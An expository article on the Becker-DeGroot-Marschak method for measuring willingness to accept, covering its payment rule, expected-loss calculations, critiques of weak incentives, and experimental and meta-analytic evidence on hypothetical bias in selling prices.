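# The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method for measuring minimum selling prices, and how to avoid hypothetical bias in survey experiments

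## What a minimum selling price is and why it is hard to ask for

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method measures the lowest price at which a person would sell something. The seller states a price, a random draw produces a second price, and the sale happens at the drawn price if it is at least as high as the stated one. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the method in 1964 for research on gambling decisions. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers have since used it for many kinds of goods.

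In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs, which sold for $6.00 at the campus bookstore, to every second student in a Cornell University class. The new owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the other students marked whether they would buy. The researchers picked one of four rounds at random and carried out its trades, so the answers had consequences. The median owner would not sell for less than about $5.25, while the median buyer would pay at most $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in later rounds.

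A person's minimum selling price, or willingness to accept (WTA), is the lowest payment for which they would give something up. Their willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price they would pay to get it. According to standard economic theory, the two should be nearly equal for something as cheap as a mug. They often are not, and economists still argue about why.

A seller's minimum selling price for a mug is the amount at which they would be equally content to keep the mug or take the money. Researchers can't observe this amount directly. They see only the ask, the price the seller states, which may be far from the true minimum. In most everyday sales, sellers have a good reason to ask for more than their minimum. If a student would part with a mug for $4 and any sale happens at the student's asking price, asking for $6 brings in two extra dollars whenever the buyer agrees. Kahneman and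 colleagues point out that sellers often profit from overstating their value, and may keep doing so out of habit when it gains them nothing, as when they answer a hypothetical question.

Researchers can ask for a minimum selling price with or without a possible trade attached. A stated-preference question has no trade attached. For example, a survey might ask, "What is the least you would accept to stay off your social media account for a month?" Respondents earn no more for an honest answer than for a careless one, and they have little reason to think hard about what a month without the account would be like. When a trade is attached, a respondent who states a low enough price actually leaves the account for a month and receives the money. Hypothetical bias is the difference between the answers people give when those answers are binding and the answers they give when they have no consequences.

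The question needs both a real trade and a trading rule that makes the seller's true minimum the best answer. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible. If the researcher paid every seller the asking price, sellers would have the same motive to inflate it as in a bazaar. The BDM method is incentive compatible under fairly general conditions, because a randomly drawn price, rather than the asking price, determines what a successful seller receives.

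To check whether people answer honestly under such a rule, researchers need a good whose true minimum selling price they already know. They can create one by setting its value themselves, which is called an induced value. If the experimenter will redeem an otherwise worthless token for $3.75, its owner has no reason to sell for less or to hold out for more. Kahneman and colleagues ran three markets in such tokens before handing out the mugs, with the same students and the same kind of price list. Median buying and selling prices were identical, and the students made 12, 11 and 10 trades where theory predicted 11 each time. These students did not haggle automatically, at least when they only had to mark yes or no beside a listed price. People who must name a price themselves do much worse, as an experiment from Potsdam shows below.

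### Price levels and treatment differences

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a questionnaire and compare the answers. For example, half of the respondents might read a short text about data leaks before stating the least money they would accept to give up an account for a month, while the other half state their price without reading the text. Because assignment is random, a difference in the average price beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the text.

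Such a survey yields both a price level, which is the average ask (say, $40 for the month), and a treatment difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average asks. Researchers usually want both. A policy analyst who wants to know what a free service is worth to its users needs the level, while a psychologist who wants to know whether privacy warnings change that worth needs only the difference.

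Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election, and found that the break made them value it less afterwards. The drop was 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Allcott and colleagues took this difference as a reason to doubt the level of the usual estimates, which may overstate how much users gain from Facebook if people value it less once they have tried living without it.

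The two results need different degrees of accuracy. Write each ask as

ask = true minimum + error

The average ask in a group is off by that group's average error, so the difference between two groups is off only by the difference between their average errors. If everybody adds $5 out of caution, both averages are $5 too high, but the difference between them is correct. If everybody asks for one and a half times their true minimum, the difference in dollars is 50% too large, but the percentage difference is still correct. The more serious problem is a treatment that changes the error itself. For example, a text about data leaks could make people value the account less and also trust the researcher less, and the loss of trust might raise their asks. Comparing average asks cannot separate the two effects.

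Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested levels and differences in the same experiment. Each of 150 participants in a laboratory at the University of Potsdam received a virtual object with an induced value, which was the amount they would get for keeping it. This was 60 experimental units for half of them and 30 for the other half. Participants typed in an ask, and the computer drew a whole number between 0 and 100. If the ask was no higher than the drawn number, the object sold at the drawn number. The ask that earned the most on average was 60 or 61 for the first group and 30 or 31 for the second.

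| | Object worth 60 | Object worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ask | 73.15 | 54.27 |
| Median ask | 75 | 60 |
| Mean ask minus true value | 13.15 | 24.27 |
| Participants with a best possible ask | 10 of 75 | 4 of 75 |

The participants' asking prices were poor measures of an object's value. Fewer than one participant in ten gave a best possible answer, and the average asking price for the cheaper object was nearly twice its value. But participants asked for clearly more when the object was worth more, and Späth concludes that researchers can use the method to compare goods even when the instructions are very short.

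That conclusion holds much better for the direction of a difference than for its size. The true gap between the objects was 30 units, but the gap between the average asks was about 19, because participants overstated the value of the cheaper object by more. Somebody who saw only the asks would think one object was worth about a third more than the other, when it was worth twice as much. Späth also calculates that 40 participants would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one observed, but doubling the value of a good is a far stronger treatment than most survey texts can be. Detecting the effect of a weaker treatment would require many more respondents, and more still if the asks again understated the true difference. The low stakes may have contributed to the errors, because 100 units were worth one euro and participants were therefore pricing an object worth 60 or 30 cents.

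### Where the method came from

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak wanted to measure utility, the number that expected utility theory assigns to each outcome to represent how much a person values it. According to the theory, people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. Anyone who knew a person's utilities and probabilities could then predict that person's choices.

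*Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (Moscati, 2016) traces two earlier attempts to measure utility in the laboratory. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee began the first in 1948, and Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel ran the second in 1954. Both teams concluded that utility was measurable, but the work was slow. Mosteller and Nogee offered participants bets in which they would either lose five cents or win some larger sum, and looked for the sum at which a participant accepted the bet half of the time. Each point on the utility curve took many offers. Fourteen people completed the experiment, which lasted about four months.

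Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, proposed to get each point from one answer. The participant owns the right to play a gamble and states the smallest amount for which they would sell it. An invented example shows how a price turns into a utility. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1; the choice of these two reference points is free, since it does not affect how gambles compare. Now give someone a ticket that pays $100 or nothing with equal probability. The ticket has an expected utility of

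½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

If the lowest price this person would take for the ticket is $40, then $40 is worth exactly as much to them as the ticket, so it has a utility of 0.5. The next ticket could pay $40 or nothing with equal probability, and the lowest price they would take for it would have a utility of 0.25. Each answer adds a point to the curve, which is why the method is called "sequential".

The shortcut created a problem that the older experiments had largely avoided. People who can only accept or refuse a real bet gain nothing by misrepresenting how much they like it, but people who name a selling price might gain by naming one higher than their true minimum, which would put a wrong point on the curve. The random price is meant to remove that incentive.

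Psychologists soon took up the procedure. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used selling prices to test whether people value gambles consistently. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced every bet separately.

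In one experiment, 173 students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and stated the lowest price they would sell it for, but no bets were played. In another, 14 students went through the full BDM procedure one at a time. The experimenter spun a roulette wheel and looked up the number in a table to get a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise, the student played the bet. Before the real rounds, the experimenter explained at length why it was in the students' interest to state exactly what each bet was worth to them, and ran up to a dozen practice rounds. The experimenter also told students that they could check a price by asking themselves whether they would be equally happy to sell the bet for that amount or play it.

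In both experiments, many students chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. When students had chosen the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 83 percent of the time if the sales were imaginary and about 56 percent if they were real. Real money may account for part of the drop, but the 14 students whose sales were real also had different bets, far more instruction and several chances to revise their answers.

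The result was a problem for the method's original purpose, because choices and prices could not disagree so often and so regularly if one set of utilities lay behind both. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually by too little when the bet is a long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One student told the experimenter that a bet's worth had changed once it was no longer next to another bet. A good payment rule can discourage haggling by giving people a reason to report the value they have in mind, but some people work out that value only when asked, and how they are asked affects the answer.

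### An auction without rival bidders

Researchers often describe the BDM method as an auction because it resembles a second-price auction, although participants don't bid against each other. In the selling version of a second-price auction, several owners submit sealed asks, and the owner with the lowest ask sells at the second-lowest ask. An owner's ask therefore determines whether they sell, but not the price they receive. The BDM method works the same way, except that a random number replaces the rival's ask.

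The idea behind the BDM method is older than the 1964 paper. Vickrey (1961) considered a marketing agency that needs to know the true supply and demand of the traders it deals with. The agency could buy and sell on terms under which traders could not gain from a false report and might lose by it. Vickrey warned that this would be expensive. A BDM experiment is also expensive, because the researcher is the buyer and has to fund every sale.

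In other respects, BDM is only loosely like an auction. Participants do not compete for a single sale, so in a session of twenty, all of them or none of them may sell. The drawn price also does not reflect what other people think the good is worth. Späth's paper calls the Potsdam task a second-price selling auction, but the participants read only about an object, their own price and a random selling price.

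Goethe tried something similar with a buyer in 1797. He left a sealed note with his lawyer stating the lowest sum he would take for his poem *Hermann and Dorothea*, and invited a publisher to make an offer. If the offer was above the sealed sum, the publisher would get the poem and pay only the sealed sum. If it was lower, there would be no deal. The publisher had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him, as long as he did not know the sum in the note. But the lawyer told the publisher the sum, and Goethe never learned how much he would have been willing to pay.

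## The payment rule and why an honest ask is best

Goethe's lawyer could give the price away because Goethe had fixed it in advance. In the BDM method, the researcher normally draws the price after the seller has stated an ask, so there is nothing to leak. One round of the selling version goes as follows:

1. The participant receives a good, such as a pen, and owns it.
2. The participant states an ask.
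3. The researcher draws a price at random from a known range, say $0 to $4.
4. The researcher compares the drawn price with the ask.
5. If the drawn price is at least as high as the ask, the participant hands over the pen and receives the drawn price. Otherwise the participant keeps the pen and gets no money.

If someone asks for $1.50 and the draw is $3.20, they sell the pen for $3.20. If the draw is $1.10, they keep the pen.

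The researcher also has to decide what happens when the ask equals the drawn price. In Späth's Potsdam experiment the object sold, so a seller whose object was worth 60 units did equally well by asking 60 or 61. The two asks led to different results only if the computer drew 60. In that case, a seller who asked 60 received 60 units, while one who asked 61 kept an object worth the same amount.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had gamblers at a Las Vegas casino price bets in a game played with their own money. To help players find an honest price, they told them to keep raising it for as long as they would rather play the bet than sell it at that price. They gave much the same advice in their student experiment.

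### The proof by cases

Suppose the pen owner's true minimum is $2. The table compares an honest ask of $2 with asks of $3 and $1.

| Ask | Drawn price | Result of this ask | Result of asking $2 | Loss from the false ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Below $2 | Keeps the pen | Keeps the pen | None |
| $3 | At least $2, below $3 | Keeps the pen | Sells at the drawn price | Drawn price minus $2 |
| $3 | $3 or more | Sells at the drawn price | Sells at the drawn price | None |
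| $1 | Below $1 | Keeps the pen | Keeps the pen | None |
| $1 | At least $1, below $2 | Sells at the drawn price | Keeps the pen | $2 minus the drawn price |
| $1 | $2 or more | Sells at the drawn price | Sells at the drawn price | None |

A false ask matters only when the drawn price falls between the ask and the true minimum. Suppose a pen is worth $2 to its owner. If the owner asks for $3 and the draw is $2.60, they keep the pen and miss a gain of 60 cents. If they ask for $1 and the draw is $1.30, they have to sell for 70 cents less than the pen is worth to them. The same reasoning applies to any true minimum and any false ask.

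Game theorists call an honest ask a weakly dominant strategy here, which means that no other ask does better for any draw, and every other ask does worse for some possible draw. The dominance is "weak" because an honest ask and a dishonest one lead to the same result for some draws. An honest seller always ends up with whichever they value more, the pen or the drawn price.

An honest ask is best whatever the seller's attitude to risk and beliefs about how likely each price is. But the draw must not depend on the ask. If sellers suspect that a high ask will lead the researcher to pick a higher price, the proof no longer applies to them. The proof also assumes that the good has a fixed value to its owner, which some preferences over lotteries, gains and losses violate, as a later section explains.

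### The expected payoff

The table does not show how much a false ask costs on average, which depends on how likely each price is. Let v be the true minimum, b the ask, and L and H the lowest and highest possible prices. The probability density f(p) describes how likely the draw is to land near the price p, and F(b) is the probability that it lands below the ask. The seller keeps a good worth v with probability F(b) and otherwise receives the drawn price, so the expected payoff is

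U(b) = v F(b) + ∫_b^H p f(p) dp

A slightly higher ask changes the result only if the draw lands almost exactly at b. In that case, the seller keeps a good worth v instead of receiving b. The derivative of the expected payoff is therefore

U′(b) = v f(b) − b f(b) = (v − b) f(b)

The derivative is positive when the ask b is below v and negative when b is above v, so the expected payoff is highest at b = v. This holds for any price distribution in which prices near v can come up. The formula describes a risk-neutral seller, one who cares only about the average payoff.

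The result would be very different if successful sellers received their own ask. Suppose that every price in the range is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform distribution. The ask is then low enough for a sale with probability (H − b)/(H − L), and a sale brings the seller b − v more than keeping the good. The expected gain is

(b − v)(H − b)/(H − L)

This is zero if the seller asks for v, because the sale then brings no profit, and zero again at H, because a sale almost never happens. The best ask for a risk-neutral seller is halfway between the two:

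b = (v + H)/2

The owner of the $2 pen should now ask for $3 if the highest possible price is $4, and for $5 if it is $8. A risk-averse seller would ask for somewhat less, to make a sale more likely, but still more than $2.

Paying sellers their ask would distort treatment differences as well as price levels. If one group's true minimum is $2 and another's is $3, and prices go up to $4, their best asks are $3 and $3.50, which halves the difference between the groups. Participants who mistakenly think the BDM rule pays them their ask have the same reason to inflate it, and a later section covers how many make this mistake.

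### The expected loss from a false ask

Under the real BDM rule, a seller who asks for b instead of v loses on average

U(v) − U(b) = ∫_v^b (p − v) f(p) dp

If all prices are equally likely and both b and v lie within the range, this becomes

(b − v)² / (2(H − L))

The formula is a probability multiplied by an average loss. The draw lands between v and b with probability (b − v)/(H − L), and when it does, the seller loses (b − v)/2 on average. If the owner of the $2 pen asks for $3 and prices run from $0 to $4, the draw lands between $2 and $3 a quarter of the time, and the seller then loses 50 cents on average. The expected loss is 12.5 cents. Doubling the range halves the chance of landing there, so the expected loss falls to 6.25 cents.

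| | Prices from $0 to $4 | Prices from $0 to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff from asking $2 | $2.50 | $4.25 |
| Expected payoff from asking $3 | $2.375 | $4.1875 |
| Expected loss from asking $3 | 12.5 cents | 6.25 cents |
| Researcher's expected payment to an honest seller | $1.50 | $3.75 |

The wider range costs the researcher two and a half times as much and gives the seller half as much reason to be accurate.

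The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost almost nothing. An ask that is 10 cents too high costs the seller an eighth of a cent with the narrower range. Even a large error can cost little if the good is cheap. The median seller of the cheaper object in Potsdam asked for 60 units when the object was worth 30, which cost the seller a little over 4 units on average, or about 4 euro cents.

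### Harrison's critique

Glenn Harrison first raised this problem for auctions in which the winner pays their own bid, in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989). He argued that researchers should judge bids by how much expected income they cost the bidder, rather than by how far they are from the predicted bid. By that standard, the evidence against the usual theory of bidding was too weak to reject it. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) disputed the critique in a comment of the same title. Harrison's reply that year included a calculation for the BDM method.

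In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, Harrison (1994) repeats figures based on an experiment by David Grether and Charles Plott, who asked students for their selling prices for gambles and drew prices between 0 and 999 cents. An ask that was off by 45 cents cost a student 1 cent on average, and an ask that was off by a dollar cost 5 cents. The gambles had expected values between $1.35 and $3.86, so a dollar was a large mistake. Grether and Plott also paid for only one of each student's 18 decisions, which cut the expected cost of a one-dollar mistake to less than a third of a cent.

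Harrison's standard for a good experiment, payoff dominance, requires the best answer to earn enough more than other answers to outweigh the trouble of finding and giving it. Nobody can measure this trouble exactly, so Harrison recommends that researchers report how large it would have to be to make participants indifferent to their mistakes. If that amount is a third of a cent, participants have very little reason to be careful.

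Harrison then repeated the experiment with economics students at the University of Western Ontario. The aim was to look for the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Reversals made up 45% of the answer pairs from students whose pay depended on their answers, and 49% of those from students who received a fixed amount. Inconsistent decisions cost the students in the first group only 0.6 cents each on average.

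If weak incentives cause the reversals, stronger incentives should reduce them. Harrison cut the price range to between 0 and 500 cents, which doubled the cost of any error, but the reversal rate was 46%. The penalty was still tiny after doubling, so this result is weak evidence either way. The rate fell to 10% for pairs of bets whose expected values differed by a full dollar, which Harrison takes as partial support for the critique. But it also takes a much larger pricing error to put such bets in the wrong order, so reversals should become rarer even if students ignore the money. Most groups also had only 12 to 25 students.

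The Las Vegas experiment does not fully answer the critique, because its players had much more at stake in the bets than in the prices. They gambled with their own money and could win or lose more than $80. They priced the riskier bet higher in 81% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer one from a pair of favourable bets, and Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the source of the bias was "cognitive, not motivational". But a player who priced a bet perfectly could expect to earn only two chips more than one who asked for so much that the dealer never bought it. In 32 of the 53 completed games, a chip was worth five cents, so even an absurdly high price cost the player only about ten cents.

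An honest ask remains the best strategy however little a mistake costs, so a weak penalty does not by itself push asks up or down. But when the penalty is weak, a seller who starts high out of bargaining habit, or who picks a round number to be done with the question, loses very little money. Harrison's critique matters more for a shared habit of asking too much than for random errors, which mostly cancel out in a large sample.

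### Little reason to work out the value

The proof by cases assumes that the seller already knows their true minimum. For an unfamiliar good, the seller may have to work it out, and the expected-loss formula shows how little they gain from doing so. Suppose a gadget is equally likely to be worth $1 or $3 to its owner, and prices run from $0 to $4. A risk-neutral owner who doesn't investigate should ask for $2, which will be a dollar too high or a dollar too low. Either way, the expected loss is 12.5 cents, so finding out the right value is worth at most 12.5 cents of the owner's time.

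Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study this problem for buying prices. In their model, people can spend resources to learn what a product is worth to them. The BDM method can then produce a worse estimate of the average value than a researcher could make from participants' initial beliefs, without asking for prices.

Camara and colleagues' solution is to add a bet. Before participants state their own prices, they predict the average price the group will state, and they receive a bonus for accuracy. The researcher can make this bonus as large as necessary, whereas the loss from stating a false price depends on the value of the good and the price range. The bonus gives participants a reason to learn about the product, and they keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to each other and cancel out. Camara and colleagues prove this for large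 groups, and only for the average value. They also prove that no procedure can give the same guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

### Changing the distribution of prices

Most researchers make every price in the range equally likely, which is easy to explain but doesn't maximize the penalty for a wrong ask. A mistake costs money only when the draw lands between the ask and the true minimum, so the penalty for small and moderate errors grows if more draws land near the true minimum. Lusk, Alexander and Rousu (2004), in *Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research*, calculated the size of this effect in the buying version. With all prices between $0 and $10 equally likely, a bid that is $2 off costs 20 cents on average, whether the good is worth $2, $5 or $8 to the buyer. A bell-shaped distribution centred on the buyer's true value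 makes errors 70% to 80% more expensive.

But the researcher does not know the true value, which is why the experiment is needed. Lusk and colleagues suggest estimating it from preliminary research, and even adapting the distribution to each participant. They admit that a bell-shaped distribution is harder to explain, but think graphics or coloured balls in a bingo cage would help. The gain is still modest, since an 80% increase raises a 20-cent penalty to only 36 cents.

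### Comparison with the second-price auction

An honest ask is best for the same reason as an honest bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, noted that bidding more than an item is worth to you can only add wins at a loss, while bidding less can only lose you a worthwhile purchase. For a buyer facing one honest rival, the auction and the BDM method have the same expected payoffs if the rival's value and the random price come from the same distribution. With more rivals, the penalties for misbidding differ between the two methods. Lusk and colleagues calculate that in an auction with ten bidders and values spread evenly between $0 and $10, bidding $2 too much costs a buyer who values the good at $8 about $1.11 on average. The same mistake costs a buyer who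 values it at $2 practically nothing, because that buyer will almost certainly lose anyway. In a selling auction, where the lowest ask wins, the larger penalties would fall on owners with low minimums instead.

Lusk and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 students, who bid for fictitious items with induced values in both procedures. When the students had high values, their errors were more than two and a half times as large under the BDM method as in the auction. When they had low values, the BDM method seemed more accurate, but the evidence was weak. So people seem to make smaller mistakes when mistakes cost more. The pattern was not perfect, since the BDM penalty is the same at every value, yet the students' errors were larger in absolute terms when their values were high.

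### Minimums above the price range

Narrowing the price range makes errors more expensive and the experiment cheaper, but it also limits what the researcher can measure. Suppose prices go up to $4 and the pen's owner would not sell for less than $6. The owner keeps the pen whether they ask for $5, $6 or $500. In the formula, F(b) equals 1 for every ask above H, so the expected payoff is v for any such ask. The seller therefore has no reason to prefer the honest number, and the researcher gets what statisticians call a censored observation, which shows only that the true minimum is above $4.

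Censored asks make the average unreliable. If the researcher counts each of them as $4, the average is too low. If the researcher uses the numbers participants typed, the average depends on the exact amounts above $4, which could not have affected anyone's payment. The median is safer because it does not depend on how far above $4 those asks are. If 30% of participants have true minimums above $4 and everybody answers honestly, the median is still correct.

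Censoring can also hide a treatment effect. Suppose a text about data leaks lowers a person's true minimum for giving up an account from $90 to $60, but the highest price that can be drawn is $50. The person should refuse every possible price both before and after reading the text, so the experiment cannot detect the change. It would detect a change only in people whose minimum ends up below $50.

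The researcher can avoid most censoring by setting H well above what almost anyone would demand, but this makes the draws expensive and the penalties small. According to *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, the upper limit also tends to influence the asks, although under the payment rule it should not affect any seller whose minimum lies within the range.

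## How answers change when no sale can follow

In a survey where respondents have nothing to sell and no price is drawn, they no longer face even a small penalty for misstating their minimum selling price. Their answers then depend on motives that real money might have outweighed.

### Why unpaid answers drift

Contingent valuation surveys ask what people would pay or accept for something without a market price, such as cleaner air. Bishop, Heberlein and colleagues (1984), in *Does Contingent Valuation Work?*, give two reasons why the answers may differ from real behaviour. Respondents may not think hard, because a mistaken answer has no consequences for them, and even those who do may predict their own behaviour badly, because they have never traded such a thing. People usually settle on a price over several purchases, after talking to their families and comparing substitutes, whereas a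 questionnaire gives them a few minutes.

Careless answers can be too high or too low, but they are also easier to influence. Bishop and colleagues saw this when they asked Wisconsin hunters how much they would pay for a deer-hunting permit. Each hunter received a random starting price between $1 and $500, which an interviewer then raised or lowered by telephone to find the most the hunter would pay. A starting price that was $100 higher raised the final answer by about $15 when the purchase was hypothetical, but the starting price had no detectable effect when the purchase was real.

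Respondents may also want to please the researcher or look good. Somebody who goes along with a proposed trade to be helpful will ask for too little as a seller and offer too much as a buyer. Somebody who wants to show that they care about a wetland may put a high price on it in either role. *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1979) recalls a classic 1930s study of how much words and actions can differ. La Piere wrote to 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 91 percent said no. A Chinese guest had already visited all 251, and only one had refused service. Owners could say no by letter without losing the business they would have lost by turning a guest away.

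In an imaginary trade, buyers also do not have to forgo other things the money could buy, and sellers do not have to part with the good, so buyers may offer too much and sellers may accept too little.

Bargaining habits work in the opposite direction, because hagglers start high when they sell and low when they buy. Morone and Tiranzoni (2024), in *From Hypothetical to Real*, studied 250 negotiations from *Pawn Stars*, a television series set in a Las Vegas pawn shop. On average, sellers opened at about 2.3 times the final offer. Morone and Tiranzoni call this gap hypothetical bias, but nobody expects an opening price in a negotiation to be the seller's true minimum. The figure instead suggests how much habit could add to an asking price if sellers answer a survey the way they would answer a pawnbroker.

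Finally, respondents may try to influence a policy or a price. Hunters who fear a higher licence fee have a reason to understate what they would pay, and people who hope for more free public land have a reason to overstate it. Real money does not remove this motive. Bishop and colleagues point out that a person could turn down a real cash offer to push a study's results upward. But that person would have to give up the money.

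| Reason for a false answer | Effect on selling price | Effect on buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Up or down | Up or down |
| Going along with the proposed trade | Down | Up |
| Not feeling the loss of what one gives up | Down | Up |
| Showing that the good matters | Up | Up |
| Bargaining habit | Up | Down |
| Influencing a policy or price | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim |

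Researchers use the term hypothetical bias for both overstated buying prices and overstated selling prices, although the two have opposite consequences. A company that relies on overstated buying prices will expect too many sales, while a government that relies on overstated selling prices will expect too few people to accept its compensation. Several of the motives in the table also raise one price and lower the other, so evidence that people overstate what they would pay doesn't show that they overstate what they would accept.

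### Hunting permits in Wisconsin

Bishop and Heberlein ran the first well-known comparison of real and imaginary sales outside the laboratory. The state of Wisconsin had issued nearly 14,000 permits, each allowing its holder to shoot one goose in the Horicon Zone between 1 and 15 October 1978. Bishop and Heberlein mailed each of 237 randomly chosen permit holders a cheque for between $1 and $200 and told them to return either the cheque or the permit. A separate sample of 353 hunters received a questionnaire about imaginary offers.

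Each hunter saw a single offer for their permit and could only accept or refuse it. The researchers estimated the average value of a permit from how the answers varied with the amount offered. The estimate was $63 when the cheques were real and $101, or 60% more, when the offers were hypothetical. For all the permits together, the total was $880,000 based on the real offers and about $1.4 million based on the hypothetical ones.

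The real offers were a sound standard of comparison in that hunters could not get a bigger cheque by holding out. The researchers had assigned the amounts at random and in advance, so a hunter did best by accepting any amount above their true minimum. But the groups differed in more than whether the answer counted, because only the hunters with real offers had a cheque in their hands. The sight of it may have tempted some of them to sell.

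The questionnaire also asked what hunters would pay for a permit, and the average answer was $21. Bishop and Heberlein concluded that imaginary selling prices are too high and imaginary buying prices too low. Their evidence about buying prices is weak, because they never sold anyone a permit. They compared the $21 with the $63 from real sales, but selling prices often exceed buying prices even when both are real. They also compared it with an estimate based on what hunters spent on travel, but that estimate ranged from $11 to $45 depending on how they valued the hunters' time.

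In 1983, the same research group tried again with a scarcer good and found a different pattern. The state had received 5,349 applications for 150 permits to hunt deer for one day at Sandhill, a fenced wildlife area, and had drawn the winners by lot. Bishop and colleagues invited half of the winners to name a selling price in a real auction, and bought permits from the four who asked for the least. The other half were given nearly identical forms for an imaginary auction.

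| | Real auction | Imaginary auction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ask | $1,184 | $833 |
| Median ask | $550 | $102 |

These figures leave out one hunter in the real auction who asked for $1 million. The difference between the means is not statistically significant, but the asks varied so much that it would have had to be about $870 to reach significance. The medians, which a few enormous asks cannot distort, are much further apart, and the hunters with real money at stake had the higher median.

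The payment rule could explain this. The university paid each of the four successful sellers their own ask, which gave hunters in the real auction a reason to inflate their asks. Bishop and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the other hunters' asks made people even more cautious. The real asks were therefore probably too high, which makes them a poor check on whether the imaginary ones were accurate. A gap between paid and unpaid answers is a good measure of hypothetical bias only if the people who are paid do best by answering honestly.

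The results for buying prices were clearer. Hunters who had lost the lottery offered $19 to $25 on average in four kinds of real auction, and $32 to $43 in the imaginary versions. In the auction where winners paid the fifth-highest bid, which makes an honest bid the best one, the averages were $25 for real bids and $42 for imaginary ones. This contradicts the guess from the goose study that people understate what they would pay.

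### Unpaid asks that are too low

Later experiments have found hypothetical selling prices below real ones, even when the payment rule rewarded honesty. In *Calibration of willingness-to-accept*, List and Shogren (2002) asked the same people for real and hypothetical selling prices for consumer goods, using an auction in which a randomly chosen rank decides which participant's ask sets the price. People asked for less when the sale was hypothetical. But once List and Shogren allowed for stable differences between individuals, real and hypothetical asks were equivalent at the margin. If the same holds elsewhere, hypothetical asks may measure changes in value better than they measure its level.

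Asking the same people to make both real and imaginary choices may make hypothetical bias look smaller than it is. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2007), in *Hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, found a larger bias when they compared different people than when they compared each person's own real and imaginary choices. They suggest that people like to do what they have said they would do.

Liu and Tian (2021), in *Downward Hypothetical Bias in the Willingness to Accept Measure for Private Goods*, avoided this problem by giving different groups different chances of a real sale. Their experiment is also the closest to this report's subject, because it used the BDM method to measure selling prices for livestock in China. Respondents asked for about 12% less when no sale could follow than when every answer was binding. Liu and Tian had predicted the direction of this difference from a theoretical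 model in which sellers ask for too little and buyers offer too much when the trade is hypothetical. Both errors would occur if respondents gave up imaginary animals or money too easily.

The size of the gap still depends on whether the binding asks were accurate. Sellers who thought they would receive their own ask would have inflated it when the sale was real and had less reason to when it was hypothetical. Some of the 12% could come from that misunderstanding.

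In the direct evidence on selling prices, hypothetical asking prices erred in both directions. They were 60% too high for goose permits and about 12% too low for livestock. The hunters responded to a price someone else had set, while the livestock sellers had to name their own. The experiments also differ in country, good and decade, so nobody can tell from these two which difference mattered.

### What the meta-analyses cover

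Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias by dividing the average unpaid value by the average paid value, so a ratio of 1 means no bias and a ratio of 2 means that unpaid respondents stated twice as much. In 2001, List and Gallet published an influential meta-analysis that combined 58 such ratios from 29 studies. They found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average, and that the bias was worse for selling prices than for buying prices. They had expected this difference because most people have more practice at buying than selling.

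Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, checked List and Gallet's data against the original studies. Only eight of the ratios concerned selling prices, and two of these, 28.2 and 25.8, came from a single study, by Brookshire and Coursey (1987). The other six averaged about 1.5 at most. Brookshire and Coursey obtained the unpaid values with an open question and the paid ones with an auction, so the change of method may have caused much of the gap. When Murphy and colleagues dropped the two extreme ratios, the difference in bias between selling and buying prices was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether the two are equally biased.

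They also found that the goose study had apparently been entered in the data as the hypothetical buying price divided by the real selling price. That ratio would be 21/63, or about 0.33, so a study famous for finding overstated selling prices would count as a case of understatement.

For their own meta-analysis, Murphy and colleagues kept only buying prices from studies that had used the same method for paid and unpaid answers. The resulting 83 ratios of unpaid to paid values, from 28 studies, had a mean of 2.60 but a median of 1.35. A few very large ratios can produce such a gap. For example, the made-up series 1, 1.1, 1.35, 1.5 and 8 has almost the same mean and median. The common claim that people overstate their values two- or threefold therefore fits the average but is too high for the typical study.

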